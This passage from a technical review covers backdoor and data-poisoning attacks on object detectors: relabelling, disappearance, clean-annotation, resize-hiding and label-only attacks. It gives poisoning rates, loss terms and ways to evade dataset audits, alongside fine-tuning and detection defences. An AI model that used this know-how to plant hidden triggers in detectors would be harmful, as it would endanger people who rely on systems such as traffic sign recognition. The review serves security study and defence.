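Under the zero-size-box attack, FCOS still found 71% of the triggered objects and Faster R-CNN more than half. Only DINO really stopped detecting them, yet mAP alone makes the attack look almost completely effective against all three detectors. Loosely fitting boxes may add to the gap between mAP and ASR, because COCO's mAP also applies stricter overlap thresholds than this ASR does.

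### When the true label stays

The ASR for relabelling is not affected by any remaining box of the true class, so Dunnett and colleagues also report the *true detection rate* (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their true class. Both measures require an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5 with the object's annotated box. A relabelling attack that replaces the true label has a high ASR and a low TDR. For disappearance, one number is enough because the ASR is 1 − TDR.

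They also test each object separately. If a photograph shows a person, a dog and a car, and the target class is "person", they make two test images, one with a trigger only on the dog and one with a trigger only on the car. BadDet puts triggers on every object outside the target class at once, so the trigger on the car could in principle have changed the dog's label.

BadDet's regional misclassification attack against FCOS on COCO had an ASR of 99.45% and a TDR of 75.94%, meaning that 99.45% of triggered objects received a box of the target class and 75.94% kept a box of their true class. Only 0.55% lacked a target-class box, so at least 75.94 − 0.55 = 75.39% had both. For these objects, the attack added a label without removing the old one. How much this matters depends on the system that uses the detector. A car that brakes for any "stop sign" box would still stop at a triggered stop sign,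 but one that uses only the highest-scoring box might not. Neither ASR nor TDR measures which of the two boxes scores higher.

BadDet also measures mAP on triggered images against the true annotations, and this score is higher when a correct box, such as "dog", survives the attack. In the regional misclassification attack on COCO, Faster R-CNN scored 5.3, compared with 36.1 on clean images, and YOLOv3 scored 9.8, compared with 53.4, so few true labels can have survived with high confidence. On VOC the two detectors scored 29.1 and 34.4, so more objects could have had both a true and a false box.

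In their re-test of BadDet, Dunnett and colleagues poisoned only one object per image, so at the same poisoning rate their detectors were trained on fewer false labels than BadDet's. This may explain part of the disagreement.

They also left out small objects. Their trigger is a square a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels, and they discarded any trigger below 4 pixels, which excludes objects less than 40 pixels across on their shorter side. Small objects had lowered BadDet's original ASR on COCO, so this exclusion probably accounts for some of the rise to 99%.

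### Triggers of a different size or in a different place

Dunnett and colleagues also object to testing attacks only with triggers like those in training. Their main example is Align, a disappearance attack that leaves all annotations unchanged and puts triggers of one fixed size in the background of training images. Its original evaluation put triggers of that same size on test objects. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to each object, Align's ASR fell from 61.81% to 38.23% in Faster R-CNN, from 55.98% to 33.35% in FCOS and from 50.66% to 32.15% in DINO. Training with background triggers of random sizes removed the gap, and DINO then reached 79.92% with scaled triggers.

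Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, found a similar dependence in DETR, an earlier transformer-based detector. They trained it to call every object "person" when a 50-by-50-pixel patch covered the top left corner of the image. The attack worked on 87% of objects with the same patch in the same corner, about 70% when the patch was enlarged to 100 pixels, and less than 10% when it was shrunk to 10 pixels.

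Position mattered even more. They trained more detectors with patches of 10 to 40 pixels in the corner, then moved the patch over a grid of 144 positions covering the image. The attack success rate averaged only about 4% over the grid.

The objection applies less to BadDet, which lost hardly anything when trigger positions were random in both training and testing. Together, these experiments suggest that a detector can learn to respond to a trigger of any size and in any place, but does so reliably only if the triggers in the poisoned training images also vary in size and position.

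### A penalty on the true class

BadDet+ is meant to remove the true label as well as add the false one. Its attacker controls training, poisons the dataset much as in BadDet, and adds a term to the loss. In each poisoned image, the training program looks for predicted boxes that overlap the triggered object and takes the value z that each gives to the object's true class. This value, called a *logit*, can be any number, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The program then adds the penalty

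−log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

where τ is a threshold that sets how low the logit has to go before the penalty fades. A triggered stop sign that the network still recognises confidently costs far more than one it has already stopped recognising.

| σ(z − τ) | Penalty | Slope of the penalty with respect to z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

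Dunnett and colleagues call this a *log-barrier* penalty because it grows without limit as σ approaches 1. The last column determines how hard training pushes the logit down. The slope equals σ(z − τ), so the push approaches a constant for confident predictions and weakens once the true class has a low score. Even a very confident "stop sign" prediction therefore can't produce a gradient large enough to damage the rest of the network. The full training loss is the detector's ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty. The attacker chooses λ, which was 1 for FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO and 0.001 for YOLOv5.

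Faster R-CNN needs a different version because it uses a *softmax*, which makes the scores of all classes, including background, add up to 1. The logit of one class then means little without the others. Dunnett and colleagues replace z with the log-odds of the true class y against all the rest:

ℓ = z_y − log Σ e^(z_c), summed over every class c other than y

Suppose the logits on a triggered sign are 3 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for background, and τ is 0. The log-odds of "stop" are 3 − log(e + 1), or about 1.69, which gives it a probability of 0.84. The penalty is −log(1 − 0.84), about 1.86. If training lowers the logit for "stop" from 3 to 1 without changing the others, "stop" and "speed limit" become equally likely.

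The penalty lowers the true class's logit without specifying a replacement. Lowering that logit by 2 multiplies the odds of every other class against it, including background, by e², or about 7.4. The edited annotations determine which class replaces it. If the attacker has changed a stop sign's annotation to "speed limit", the ordinary loss raises "speed limit", and if the attacker has removed the annotation, it trains the predictions on the sign towards background. The penalty lowers "stop" in both cases. Dunnett and colleagues can therefore treat disappearance as relabelling to "background" and use the same penalty for both attacks.

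Dunnett and colleagues support this with a proof that the penalty is enough to create a backdoor and leaves clean predictions unchanged to a first approximation. The proof assumes a linear final classification layer and trigger features that are uncorrelated with those of ordinary objects. Real detectors meet these conditions only roughly. For example, DINO's clean mAP on traffic signs fell from 59.3 to 53.4 when the researchers trained it to relabel signs with triggers in random positions.

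### Results on COCO and traffic signs

On COCO, BadDet+ matched BadDet's ASR for relabelling but left the true label on at most 3.18% of triggered objects, compared with more than 40% for BadDet in every detector tested. For disappearance, the ASR of BadDet+ was never below 96.46%. Neither improvement came with an unusual loss of clean mAP.

Dunnett and colleagues then used the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), with a blue square as the trigger, and added YOLOv5 to the detectors. In the "fixed" columns of the next table, the trigger was in the same position on the sign in training and testing, and the figures are averages over models trained with different trigger positions. In the "random" columns, the position varied in both training and testing.

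| Detector | Relabelling attack | ASR, fixed | TDR, fixed | ASR, random | TDR, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | BadDet | 93.25% | 34.46% | 84.90% | 66.96% |
| FCOS | BadDet+ | 96.41% | 6.75% | 93.13% | 16.96% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 95.74% | 85.74% | 93.96% | 97.87% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 97.77% | 4.12% | 97.04% | 9.13% |
| DINO | BadDet | 94.05% | 5.77% | 83.39% | 14.35% |
| DINO | BadDet+ | 95.74% | 2.00% | 90.43% | 5.39% |
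| YOLOv5 | BadDet | 96.57% | 3.14% | 93.25% | 7.64% |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet+ | 91.97% | 7.54% | 87.04% | 14.00% |

The penalty made the largest difference in Faster R-CNN. With random trigger positions, BadDet left more than 91% of the signs with both labels, so it rarely replaced one label with the other. Yet the two attacks had almost the same ASR on this detector.

In YOLOv5, the penalty made the attack less effective. BadDet had a higher ASR and a lower TDR, but lost one to two points of clean mAP. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that the best λ for this detector is zero, which removes the penalty.

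The next table gives the ASR for disappearance on the same dataset, first with fixed trigger positions and then with random ones. UBA is the zero-size-box attack. Dunnett and colleagues use a variant, UBA Box, to estimate how BadDet's disappearance attack would perform if it applied to every class instead of one. Morph is an attack designed for physical triggers.

| Detector | BadDet+ | UBA | UBA Box | Morph |
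|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.77% / 83.68% | 61.91% / 32.79% | 59.02% / 27.51% | 13.21% / 7.44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.90% / 89.38% | 4.04% / 0.00% | 4.21% / 3.93% | 12.89% / 4.21% |
| DINO | 97.75% / 92.31% | 27.99% / 8.08% | 94.40% / 87.22% | 64.29% / 57.44% |
| YOLOv5 | 92.95% / 87.08% | 65.32% / 22.63% | 65.05% / 17.32% | 54.37% / 49.51% |

BadDet+ was the only attack that worked on all four detectors. The earlier attacks hid almost no objects from Faster R-CNN, and on FCOS and YOLOv5 the two UBA attacks lost about half or more of their effect when the trigger's position varied.

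Using a blue trigger probably did not inflate BadDet+'s results. Dunnett and colleagues repeated the random-position tests on FCOS and DINO with green, red, yellow and multi-coloured squares, and blue often gave the lowest ASR. In FCOS, the ASR for disappearance rose from 83.68% with the blue square to 96.27% with the green one.

### Is poisoned data enough?

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that an attacker without influence over the training procedure can't reliably make objects disappear, and can replace labels only in limited settings. If they are right, publishing a poisoned dataset would be much less dangerous than BadDet's results suggested, and most of the danger would come from people who supply trained detectors.

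They support the claim by varying the poisoning rate on MTSD up to 100%. Raising the rate strengthened UBA and UBA Box but badly damaged clean accuracy, and it hardly affected Morph. FCOS and Faster R-CNN models attacked with BadDet relabelling kept producing duplicate labels even when every eligible training image contained a triggered object. BadDet+ improved steadily as the rate rose from 1% to 30% and did best between 30% and 75%, with a moderate loss of clean mAP. Its main experiments use 50%, which would be very conspicuous in a public dataset but is a minor obstacle for an attacker who controls training, because nobody else has to see the data.

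They attribute the failures to the poisoned annotations making up too little of the loss. FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several overlapping predictions to each object. The relabelling has to suppress the true class in all of them, because any prediction that keeps the true class leaves a duplicate box. Making an object disappear is even harder because the predictions on a triggered object become background examples, and a detector produces so many of those in every image that a few more hardly change the gradient. DINO matches one prediction to each object, which concentrates the effect of a false label.

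Dunnett and colleagues group YOLOv5 with DINO, but this part of the explanation fits YOLOv5 less well. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) points out that dense detectors, which predict at every grid position as YOLO does, may match several predictions to one object.

The loss function is a better explanation for YOLOv5. It uses binary cross-entropy, which trains a separate yes-or-no score for each class. If a triggered stop sign is now labeled "speed limit" and the network still gives "stop" a score of 0.3, the cross-entropy for "stop" is −log(0.7), or about 0.36. FCOS and DINO use *focal loss*, which gives less weight to predictions that are already nearly right. A common form multiplies the error for a wrong class by the square of that class's score. This reduces the 0.36 to about 0.03, so training does little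 to lower the remaining "stop" score. The penalty in BadDet+ helps lower it in FCOS and DINO. YOLOv5's loss already does this, and Dunnett and colleagues suspect that adding the penalty drives the model's scores to extremes and makes it overfit.

The results for YOLOv5 and DINO are also the best argument against the general claim. On traffic signs, BadDet, using poisoned data and ordinary training, replaced labels better than BadDet+ in YOLOv5 and came fairly close in DINO. Dunnett and colleagues write that BadDet works in these two detectors only at poisoning rates above 50%. But their main tests took the rates for earlier attacks from the original papers, and Chan and colleagues used 30% for this attack.

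Disappearance attacks on DINO are another exception. UBA Box hid 94.40% of signs with a fixed trigger and 87.22% with a random one, within about five points of BadDet+. DINO's clean mAP was 56 under UBA Box and 53 to 54 under BadDet+. UBA failed on signs in the same detector but hid 97.88% of objects on COCO. The outcome seems to depend on the detector, the dataset and the exact edit.

The claim is well supported for FCOS and Faster R-CNN. It is too strong for DINO and YOLOv5, although poisoned data didn't work in every case with them, since BadDet left many duplicate labels on COCO. Someone who trains one of these detectors on a downloaded dataset can't assume the backdoor will fail just because the attacker didn't change the training program.

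### From pasted triggers to photographed ones

Dunnett and colleagues also tested the MTSD-trained detectors on PTSD, a set of photographs of real signs with physical triggers. The detectors had seen only digital triggers in training. The results below are for BadDet+ with fixed trigger positions.

| Detector | Relabelling ASR, pasted | Relabelling ASR, photographed | TDR, photographed | Disappearance ASR, pasted | Disappearance ASR, photographed |
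|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 96.41% | 85.16% | 44.41% | 93.77% | 59.59% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.77% | 89.80% | 26.79% | 94.90% | 61.95% |
| DINO | 95.74% | 81.54% | 18.53% | 97.75% | 85.16% |
| YOLOv5 | 91.97% | 67.66% | 30.90% | 92.95% | 65.56% |

Relabelling carried over to photographed triggers better than disappearance did in FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but the detectors also gave many of the relabelled signs their true label. In FCOS, the TDR rose from 6.75% to 44.41%. A likely reason is that a photographed trigger, with its changed colour and angle, activates the backdoor strongly enough to add the target label but not to suppress the true one.

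According to the paper's summary, this transfer is better than that of the earlier attacks. For disappearance, this is true in all four detectors, and by a wide margin in Faster R-CNN, where UBA hid only 0.53% of the photographed signs. For relabelling, it depends on the measure. BadDet had a higher ASR on photographs in Faster R-CNN (94.06%) and YOLOv5 (82.08%). Its ASR in Faster R-CNN meant little because the detector still reported 99.01% of the signs correctly, but in YOLOv5 BadDet also had the lower TDR, at 21.77%.

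### Fine-tuning against BadDet+

Dunnett and colleagues also tested whether these backdoors survive ordinary fine-tuning and FT-SAM, a variant that searches for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. They used 50 and 100 clean images from MTSD, about 2% and 4% of the training data, and repeated each test ten times with different images. In most cases, the ASR of the disappearance attack stayed above 40%. They call such defences largely insufficient. That is fair for a safety system, though 40% is less than half the attack's ASR before fine-tuning. BadDet's relabelling generally survived better than BadDet+'s, except in FCOS.

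Compressing the input images was no better as a defence. With strong JPEG compression (quality 25), the ASR for relabelling stayed above 60% in FCOS and DINO. No setting reduced the ASR substantially without a large loss of mAP.

Dunnett and colleagues' later paper describes a fine-tuning method designed for detectors. The defender has a few clean images and doesn't know whether the backdoor relabels objects or hides them. For one object at a time, the method searches for a small change to the pixels inside its box that either lifts a wrong class above the detection threshold or pushes every class below it, favouring whichever is closer to succeeding. If the detector has a backdoor, the easiest change is likely to exploit some of the same weaknesses as the trigger. The method then trains the detector to recognise the object despite the change.

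The defence includes an extra loss that applies only to the predictions matched to that object. One of its terms is log(1 + e^(τ − s)), where s is the score of the true class. The BadDet+ penalty can be written as log(1 + e^(z − τ)), so the defence uses nearly the same formula with the sign reversed, and training raises the true class's score instead of lowering it. Both the attack and the defence add a separate term because, in the ordinary loss, the signal from one object is small compared with that from all the other predictions.

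Dunnett and colleagues tested this on FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO with about 5% of the clean training data. They compared it with older methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, fine-pruning and FT-SAM. On VOC, the best older method left a median ASR of 94.5% and a TDR of 15.6%, while the new method left an ASR of 16.3% and a TDR of 67.6%. On MTSD, the ASR fell to 3.7%, compared with 65.3% for the best older method, and the TDR rose from 42.7% to 86.1%. The repaired detectors lost up to about a tenth of their clean mAP. With a quarter as many clean images, the median ASR was still only 26.9% on VOC and 10.8% on MTSD.

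Relabelling was easier to remove than disappearance. On VOC, the median ASR after the repair was 12.6% for relabelling and 37.9% for disappearance. On MTSD, it was 1.4% and 25.1%. The extra loss helped greatly against relabelling, but for disappearance it made no real difference on VOC and raised the ASR on MTSD from 13.8% to 25.1%. The method starts from objects that are really in the image, so it doesn't address backdoors that make a detector report a person on an empty road.

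## Attacks that leave boxes and labels, or images, untouched

The owner of a dataset can find many poisoned annotations by drawing the boxes on the images and looking for false, missing or mislabeled ones. The owner doesn't need to check many images to find signs of an attack. If the attacker altered 20% of them, as in BadDet's disappearance attack, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered image.

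Attackers can avoid this check by changing only the images or only the annotations in the training data. A *clean-annotation attack* alters images but leaves every box and label unchanged, so the annotations still match what the reviewer sees. A *clean-image attack* alters only labels, so reviewers have no pasted pattern to find, and the attacker hopes they will mistake the false labels for ordinary errors.

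### A trigger that means "background"

*Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) describes a clean-annotation attack that later papers call Align. The attacker can modify some of the training images but knows nothing else about the training.

BadDet makes objects disappear by deleting their boxes, which turns triggered objects into background examples. Align puts the trigger where the background already is. Every detector learns to report nothing in the parts of an image that have no boxes. In the YOLO loss, the term responsible for this is

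λ Σ (C − Ĉ)²

where the sum runs over all predictions that are not responsible for an object, C is the predicted confidence, Ĉ is the correct one, which is zero, and λ is a weight. A trigger in one of these places therefore always comes with a correct confidence of zero. In Faster R-CNN, the region proposal network learns the same association.

To poison an image, the attacker's program places the trigger, a small patch of random noise, at five random positions where it doesn't overlap an annotated box or another patch. In the earlier example image with a person, a dog and a car, a 30-by-30-pixel patch could go at (230, 180), between the dog and the person. The three boxes don't change and are still correct.

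At test time, the attacker puts the patch in the middle of an object. No training image shows the patch there, and the attack works only if the evidence for "background" from the patch outweighs the evidence from the object. Because the training data does not tie the patch to any class, the patch can hide objects of every class, unlike BadDet's trigger.

In an object generation attack, the attacker pastes the patch in the centre of every real object of the target class, such as hair dryers. The detector learns that the patch is a feature of hair dryers and reports one when the patch appears on empty background.

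Cheng and colleagues tested both attacks on COCO. The generation attack needed only 0.16% of the training images, or about 190 of 118,000.

| Detector | Poisoning rate, disappearance | ASR, disappearance | Same test on an honest detector | ASR, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% | 96.3% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% | 94.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% | 91.9% |

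Clean mAP fell by less than a point in every case. The disappearance test counted only objects that the detector found without the trigger and that were at least five times the patch's width and height. With a 30-by-30-pixel patch, this limits the test to objects of at least 150 by 150 pixels, so the figures don't apply to the many smaller objects in COCO.

The paper's summary gives an ASR of more than 92% at a poisoning rate of 5%. That result is for YOLOv3, where the ASR was 99.5% with patches in every training image, 92.6% with patches in 5% of them and 43.9% with patches in 1%. The attack did worse on DETR and Faster R-CNN, even with patches in every image.

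Other settings mattered little for disappearance in YOLOv3. One patch per image worked as well as five (99.3%), and so did half-transparent patches (98.7%) and a copyright mark instead of noise (99.4%). However, Cheng and colleagues poisoned every training image when they varied these settings, so the results don't show how well a single faint patch would work with only 5% of the images poisoned. For generation, shrinking the patch to 10 by 10 pixels reduced the ASR to 86.0%.

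The generation attack needs so few images because its target classes (hair dryers, toasters and scissors) are rare. An attacker who wanted to add false people by the same rule would have to alter every image with a person in it. Under this rule, the detector is also never trained on a hair dryer without the patch, so it may fail to recognise ordinary ones. The mAP can't rule this out, because it averages over 80 classes.

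Both backdoors survived fine-tuning on 21,000 clean images from VOC and COCO, with the ASR staying near 100% for generation and above 90% for disappearance. The disappearance attack is much more sensitive to trigger size, and its ASR was only 32% to 38% when Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to each object. Training with patches of random sizes fixed this, but DINO's clean mAP was then 38.5, compared with 50.4 without a backdoor.

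### A photograph that changes when software shrinks it

In *MACAB*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) hide the poisoned part of the image from the reviewer altogether. They published the attack in 2023 as TransCAB.

Photographs are usually much larger than a detector's input, so the training software shrinks them automatically, and nobody normally looks at the result. A common method, linear interpolation, can compute each pixel of the small image from at most four pixels of the large one. If the software shrinks an image to a fifth of its width and height, each pixel of the small image replaces 25 original pixels, and at least 21 of those have no effect on it. An attacker who changes mainly the pixels that do have an effect can produce an image that looks ordinary at full size but becomes a different picture when the software shrinks it.

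With a detector, the same boxes have to fit both the picture a reviewer sees and the picture used for training. Ma and colleagues therefore use two versions of one scene. One shows, for example, a bicycle and a person in a blue T-shirt, which is the trigger. The other, the *clean replica*, is the same photograph after an editing tool has removed the person and filled in the background. The reviewer sees the replica, with a correct box on the bicycle. The detector trains on the version with the person, who has no box and so is treated as background.

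Relabelling works similarly. The replica shows a dining table where the person stood, and the box and the label "dining table" are both correct. After the image is shrunk, that box contains the person, still labelled "dining table".

When Ma and colleagues used unrelated photographs instead of replicas, the boxes no longer fitted the second picture. The T-shirt then also hid bystanders, and often bicycles, from the detector, and the attack success rate for relabelling was almost 0%.

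They poisoned a VOC training set of 14,041 images and tested the detectors on 16 videos of people wearing the T-shirt. For disappearance, the ASR is the share of frames in which the detector put no "person" box on the wearer, including frames where an unpoisoned detector would also have missed them. With 20 poisoned images, or 0.14% of the set, the ASR for YOLOv4 averaged about 90%, but it varied widely with the choice of images. One random set of 20 gave 94% and another 59%. The weaker set had more pictures of people with their backs to the camera, which hid the cartoon on the shirt.

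The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's weights, but the same images don't work equally well on every detector. One set had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92% on YOLOv4 and 86% on YOLOv3. Another had an ASR of 95% on YOLOv4 but only 36% on CenterNet, a one-stage detector without anchors. Using 28 images selected for CenterNet raised the ASR on that detector to 84%.

In Faster R-CNN, the disappearance attack failed even at a poisoning rate of 3%, although relabelling succeeded in about 93% of frames with 20 poisoned images. YOLOv4 showed the opposite pattern, and relabelling had a success rate of 50% with 20 poisoned images and 98% with about 70. Ma and colleagues attribute this to how the detectors choose training examples. Faster R-CNN's first stage learns from a small random sample of the background, which rarely includes the person in the T-shirt. Its training sample is also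 more evenly balanced between objects and background than in the one-stage detectors, so a false label on an object has more weight.

*MACAB*'s summary claims more than 90% success on all four detectors, but this doesn't hold for CenterNet or for disappearance in Faster R-CNN. BadDet did hide people from Faster R-CNN, though it altered 20% of the images.

### Changing only the labels

Some companies collect their own images and pay an outside service to label them. A dishonest worker at that service can't add a trigger to the images. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) instead use a combination of objects already in the images as the trigger.

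One attack targets *multi-label classifiers*, which list the kinds of objects in an image without locating them. The attacker counts the combinations of objects in the dataset and picks a suitable one. For COCO, the choice was person, car and traffic light, which occur together in 1.5% of the images. In each of these images, the attacker deletes "traffic light" from the labels and leaves "person" and "car". The classifier learns to ignore traffic lights when people and cars are also present. The attacker can instead add a label, such as "truck" where there is none, or replace "car" with "truck".

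Chen and colleagues compared combinations of two to six categories, with 280 poisoned images for each, and found that the ASR fell as the combinations grew. Images that show only part of a combination keep their true labels. A longer combination has more possible parts, so more of the training data contradicts the backdoor.

They tested the deletion attack on two classifiers, ML-Decoder and ML-GCN. On COCO images with all three objects, versions without the backdoor missed the traffic light 9.6% and 36.6% of the time, respectively. On the images those versions got right, the backdoored ones missed it 89.1% and 96.1% of the time. These figures come from the versions with the best clean accuracy, which a user would normally keep. The 98% in the paper's summary is the highest value during training. After fine-tuning on 5,000 clean images, the backdoored ML-Decoder still had an attack success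 rate of 65%.

The attacker has little control over when the backdoor activates. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) objects that the attacker can't add the trigger to an image at will and must rely on images that naturally contain the combination. For example, a busy crossing would activate the traffic-light backdoor with no attacker present. The method also doesn't suit classifiers that give each image a single label. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* introduces a label-only attack for ordinary classifiers, with a trigger the attacker defines.

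Chen and colleagues expect their attack to work on object detectors too, but leave testing this to future work. The attack may be harder there because a multi-label classifier uses the whole image, while in a detector the person and the car may be too far from the traffic light to affect its detection. BadDet's global misclassification attack faced the same problem.

### What an auditor can find

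| Attack | What the attacker changes | What else the attacker needs | What an auditor can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align, disappearance | Background of 5% to 100% of images | A trigger on the object at test time, close to the size used in training | The same patch in many backgrounds |
| Align, generation | Every object of the target class | A rare class, to keep the number of images low | The same patch on every object of one class |
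| MACAB/TransCAB | About 0.1% to 0.5% of images | The detector's input size and the software's resizing method | Missing or wrong labels, but only in the shrunken images |
| Clean-image | Labels of all images with a certain combination | A scene that contains the combination | False labels, and a combination that is missing from the dataset |

Checking the boxes does not reveal Align, but looking at the images might. A square of noise on a wall or a road is conspicuous, especially when it recurs in thousands of pictures. The copyright mark would attract less attention, because many photographs carry one.

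MACAB's full-size images show no obvious sign of the attack. Ma and colleagues tried three existing methods for detecting images that change when shrunk, on 34 poisoned and 34 clean images. One method, which compares smoothed and original versions, missed every poisoned image. A second, which looks for unusual frequencies, missed 29% of the poisoned images and rejected 56% of the clean ones. The third shrinks each image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. With a threshold that Ma and colleagues set themselves, it caught 19 of the 34 poisoned images and rejected none of the clean ones, which is better than their conclusion that detection is ineffective suggests. At that rate it would find about 11 of the 20 poisoned images in their main attack. But 34 clean images are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, which would mean hundreds of false alarms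 in a set of 14,041.

Prevention is easier. Using an input size the attacker didn't expect disrupts the hidden picture, and so does resizing each image to different proportions before the final resize. But an attacker can prepare separate images for several common sizes, and Ma and colleagues estimate that about 60 images would cover the three usual sizes for YOLOv4. A reviewer can also check the boxes on the shrunken images, where the person in the T-shirt is visible but has no box.

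The clean-image attack is the only one of these that a careful comparison of images and labels would reveal, and it also leaves a statistical trace. Since the attacker deletes "traffic light" from every image with the full combination, the dataset contains no image with all three labels, although each pair occurs. Accuracy on clean images can also reveal the backdoor, because those images include the trigger. ML-Decoder's mAP on COCO fell only from 90.0 to 89.5, but with 80 categories, half a point is equivalent to a 40-point drop in one category. A tester who looked at traffic lights separately might notice the drop, unless the same service had also labeled the test images.

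## Triggers that affect the whole scene, offer a choice of effects or cannot be seen

An attacker who controls training can make one trigger disable detection across the whole image, choose an effect after training, or compute a faint trigger for each image.

### Too many boxes, or none

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, describe two attacks in which one trigger, anywhere in the image, affects all of it. SPONGE fills the output with false boxes. BLINDING makes the detector treat everything as background. The attacker adds the trigger to 10% of the training images, leaves every annotation alone and trains the detector on a combination of two losses:

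α₁ L_poison(triggered images) + α₂ L(clean images)

L is the detector's ordinary loss. L_poison is low when the detector fails in the way the attacker wants. The two losses conflict because the same network has to find objects in clean images and fail to find them in triggered ones. If α₁ and α₂ are badly chosen, the detector learns neither task well. Zhang and colleagues therefore recompute them during training, choosing the non-negative values that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the two gradients are at right angles and one is three times as long as the other, the longer one gets a weight of 0.1 and the shorter one 0.9, so neither task dominates the training.

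For SPONGE, L_poison has three terms, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

- The objectness term adds up, over all regions of the image, the predicted probability that the region contains an object. Training raises this sum, so patches of background begin to count as objects.
- The classification term is meant to raise the class scores of the candidate boxes, because detectors discard boxes with low scores before producing their output.
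- The area term is the average of (wh/S)² over the candidate boxes, where w and h are a box's width and height and S is the size of the image. Training lowers it, which shrinks the boxes. Small boxes overlap less, so NMS deletes fewer of them.

BLINDING needs only two terms in training, one to lower the objectness sum and one to raise the entropy of the class predictions, spreading the probability more evenly over the classes. Suppose a YOLO-style detector gives a car a confidence of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.9, for a score of 0.81. If the confidence falls to 0.3 and the probability spreads evenly over 20 classes, the score drops to 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, and the detector discards the box.

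Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5. Each test image had one chessboard trigger, an eighth of the image's width and height, at a random position. The table gives mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The last column shows the lowest score for any earlier attack in the same test.

| Detector and dataset | No backdoor, clean | SPONGE, clean | SPONGE, triggered | BLINDING, clean | BLINDING, triggered | Best earlier attack, triggered |
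|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 37.4 | 35.8 | 0.4 | 36.0 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 49.8 | 47.9 | 0.6 | 48.2 | 11.1 | 17.4 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 35.3 | 34.5 | 2.1 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 52.7 | 50.4 | 3.6 | 50.1 | 13.5 | 20.8 |

Testing with a single trigger at a random position disadvantages attacks that need a trigger on every object. BadDet's global misclassification attack is a fairer comparison because it also works with one trigger per image. It left an mAP between 14.2 and 28.3.

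False boxes alone can sharply lower mAP, so the scores for SPONGE are a poor measure of what happens to the real objects. mAP is a better guide for BLINDING, which adds no false boxes by design. YOLOv5 still scored 28.4 on triggered VOC images at the single threshold of 0.5, so the attack did not hide everything.

A separate team, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reproduced both attacks in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* and got a stronger version of BLINDING. Their 72 detectors for each attack used the same two designs and datasets, and all scored above 60 on clean images and below 5 on triggered ones at a threshold of 0.5. However, the team discarded detectors that missed these limits, so the results don't show how often the training fails. They used the detectors to test a new defence, which was needed because a scanner that searches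 for a local trigger with one victim class found none of these backdoors.

### How false boxes slow a detector down

SPONGE also increases processing time. In each round, NMS compares the highest-scoring remaining box with all the others. If 1,000 boxes all lie on one object, the first round deletes the other 999 and NMS stops after 999 comparisons. If none of the 1,000 overlap, NMS deletes nothing and makes 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons. For NMS as described here, this growth is quadratic, not factorial as Zhang and colleagues call it, so ten times as many boxes need about a hundred times as many comparisons.

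They measured the time per triggered image on a processor and two graphics cards. These are the results for COCO, in milliseconds.

| Detector | Processor | RTX 3090 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, no backdoor | 99.3 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| YOLOv5, SPONGE | 691.2 | 137.5 | 114.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, no backdoor | 1,937.5 | 94.4 | 77.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, SPONGE | 20,410.1 | 864.2 | 753.8 |

According to the paper, SPONGE makes processing 7 to 10 times slower on average, but the slow processor times dominate that average. On the graphics cards, which a real-time system would more likely use, YOLOv5 became about 22 times slower. On the faster card, its speed fell from 196 images per second to fewer than 9, too few for a camera that records 30 per second.

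The slowdown depends on NMS. In *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues point out that DETR produces a fixed number of predictions and needs no NMS. SPONGE might still fill those predictions with false objects, but it could not create extra computation. The same should be true of the NMS-free YOLO versions. In detectors that use NMS, limiting the number of boxes that enter it would cap the delay but could lose real objects in a crowded scene.

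Both attacks require an altered loss, which produces the whole effect because the annotations in the poisoned data stay correct. Classifiers have no close equivalent, because an attacker cannot multiply or remove a classifier's single label. The attack most similar to the slowdown may be a backdoor, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that targets the efficiency of dynamic-routing networks. These networks adapt the amount of computation to the input.

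### Choosing the effect after training

*AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose the trigger's effect after training, whereas every attack described so far fixes it beforehand. The attacker trains the detector together with a second network, the trigger generator, and keeps the generator. Later, the attacker enters the desired effect into the generator, which returns a trigger for it. That trigger works on any image, so it could be added to each frame of a video.

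The attacker can make all objects or only those of one class disappear, relabel all objects or turn one class into another, or add false objects. The last option is cruder because the attacker can't choose the class of the false objects. Its training annotations contain a second, shifted copy of each real box.

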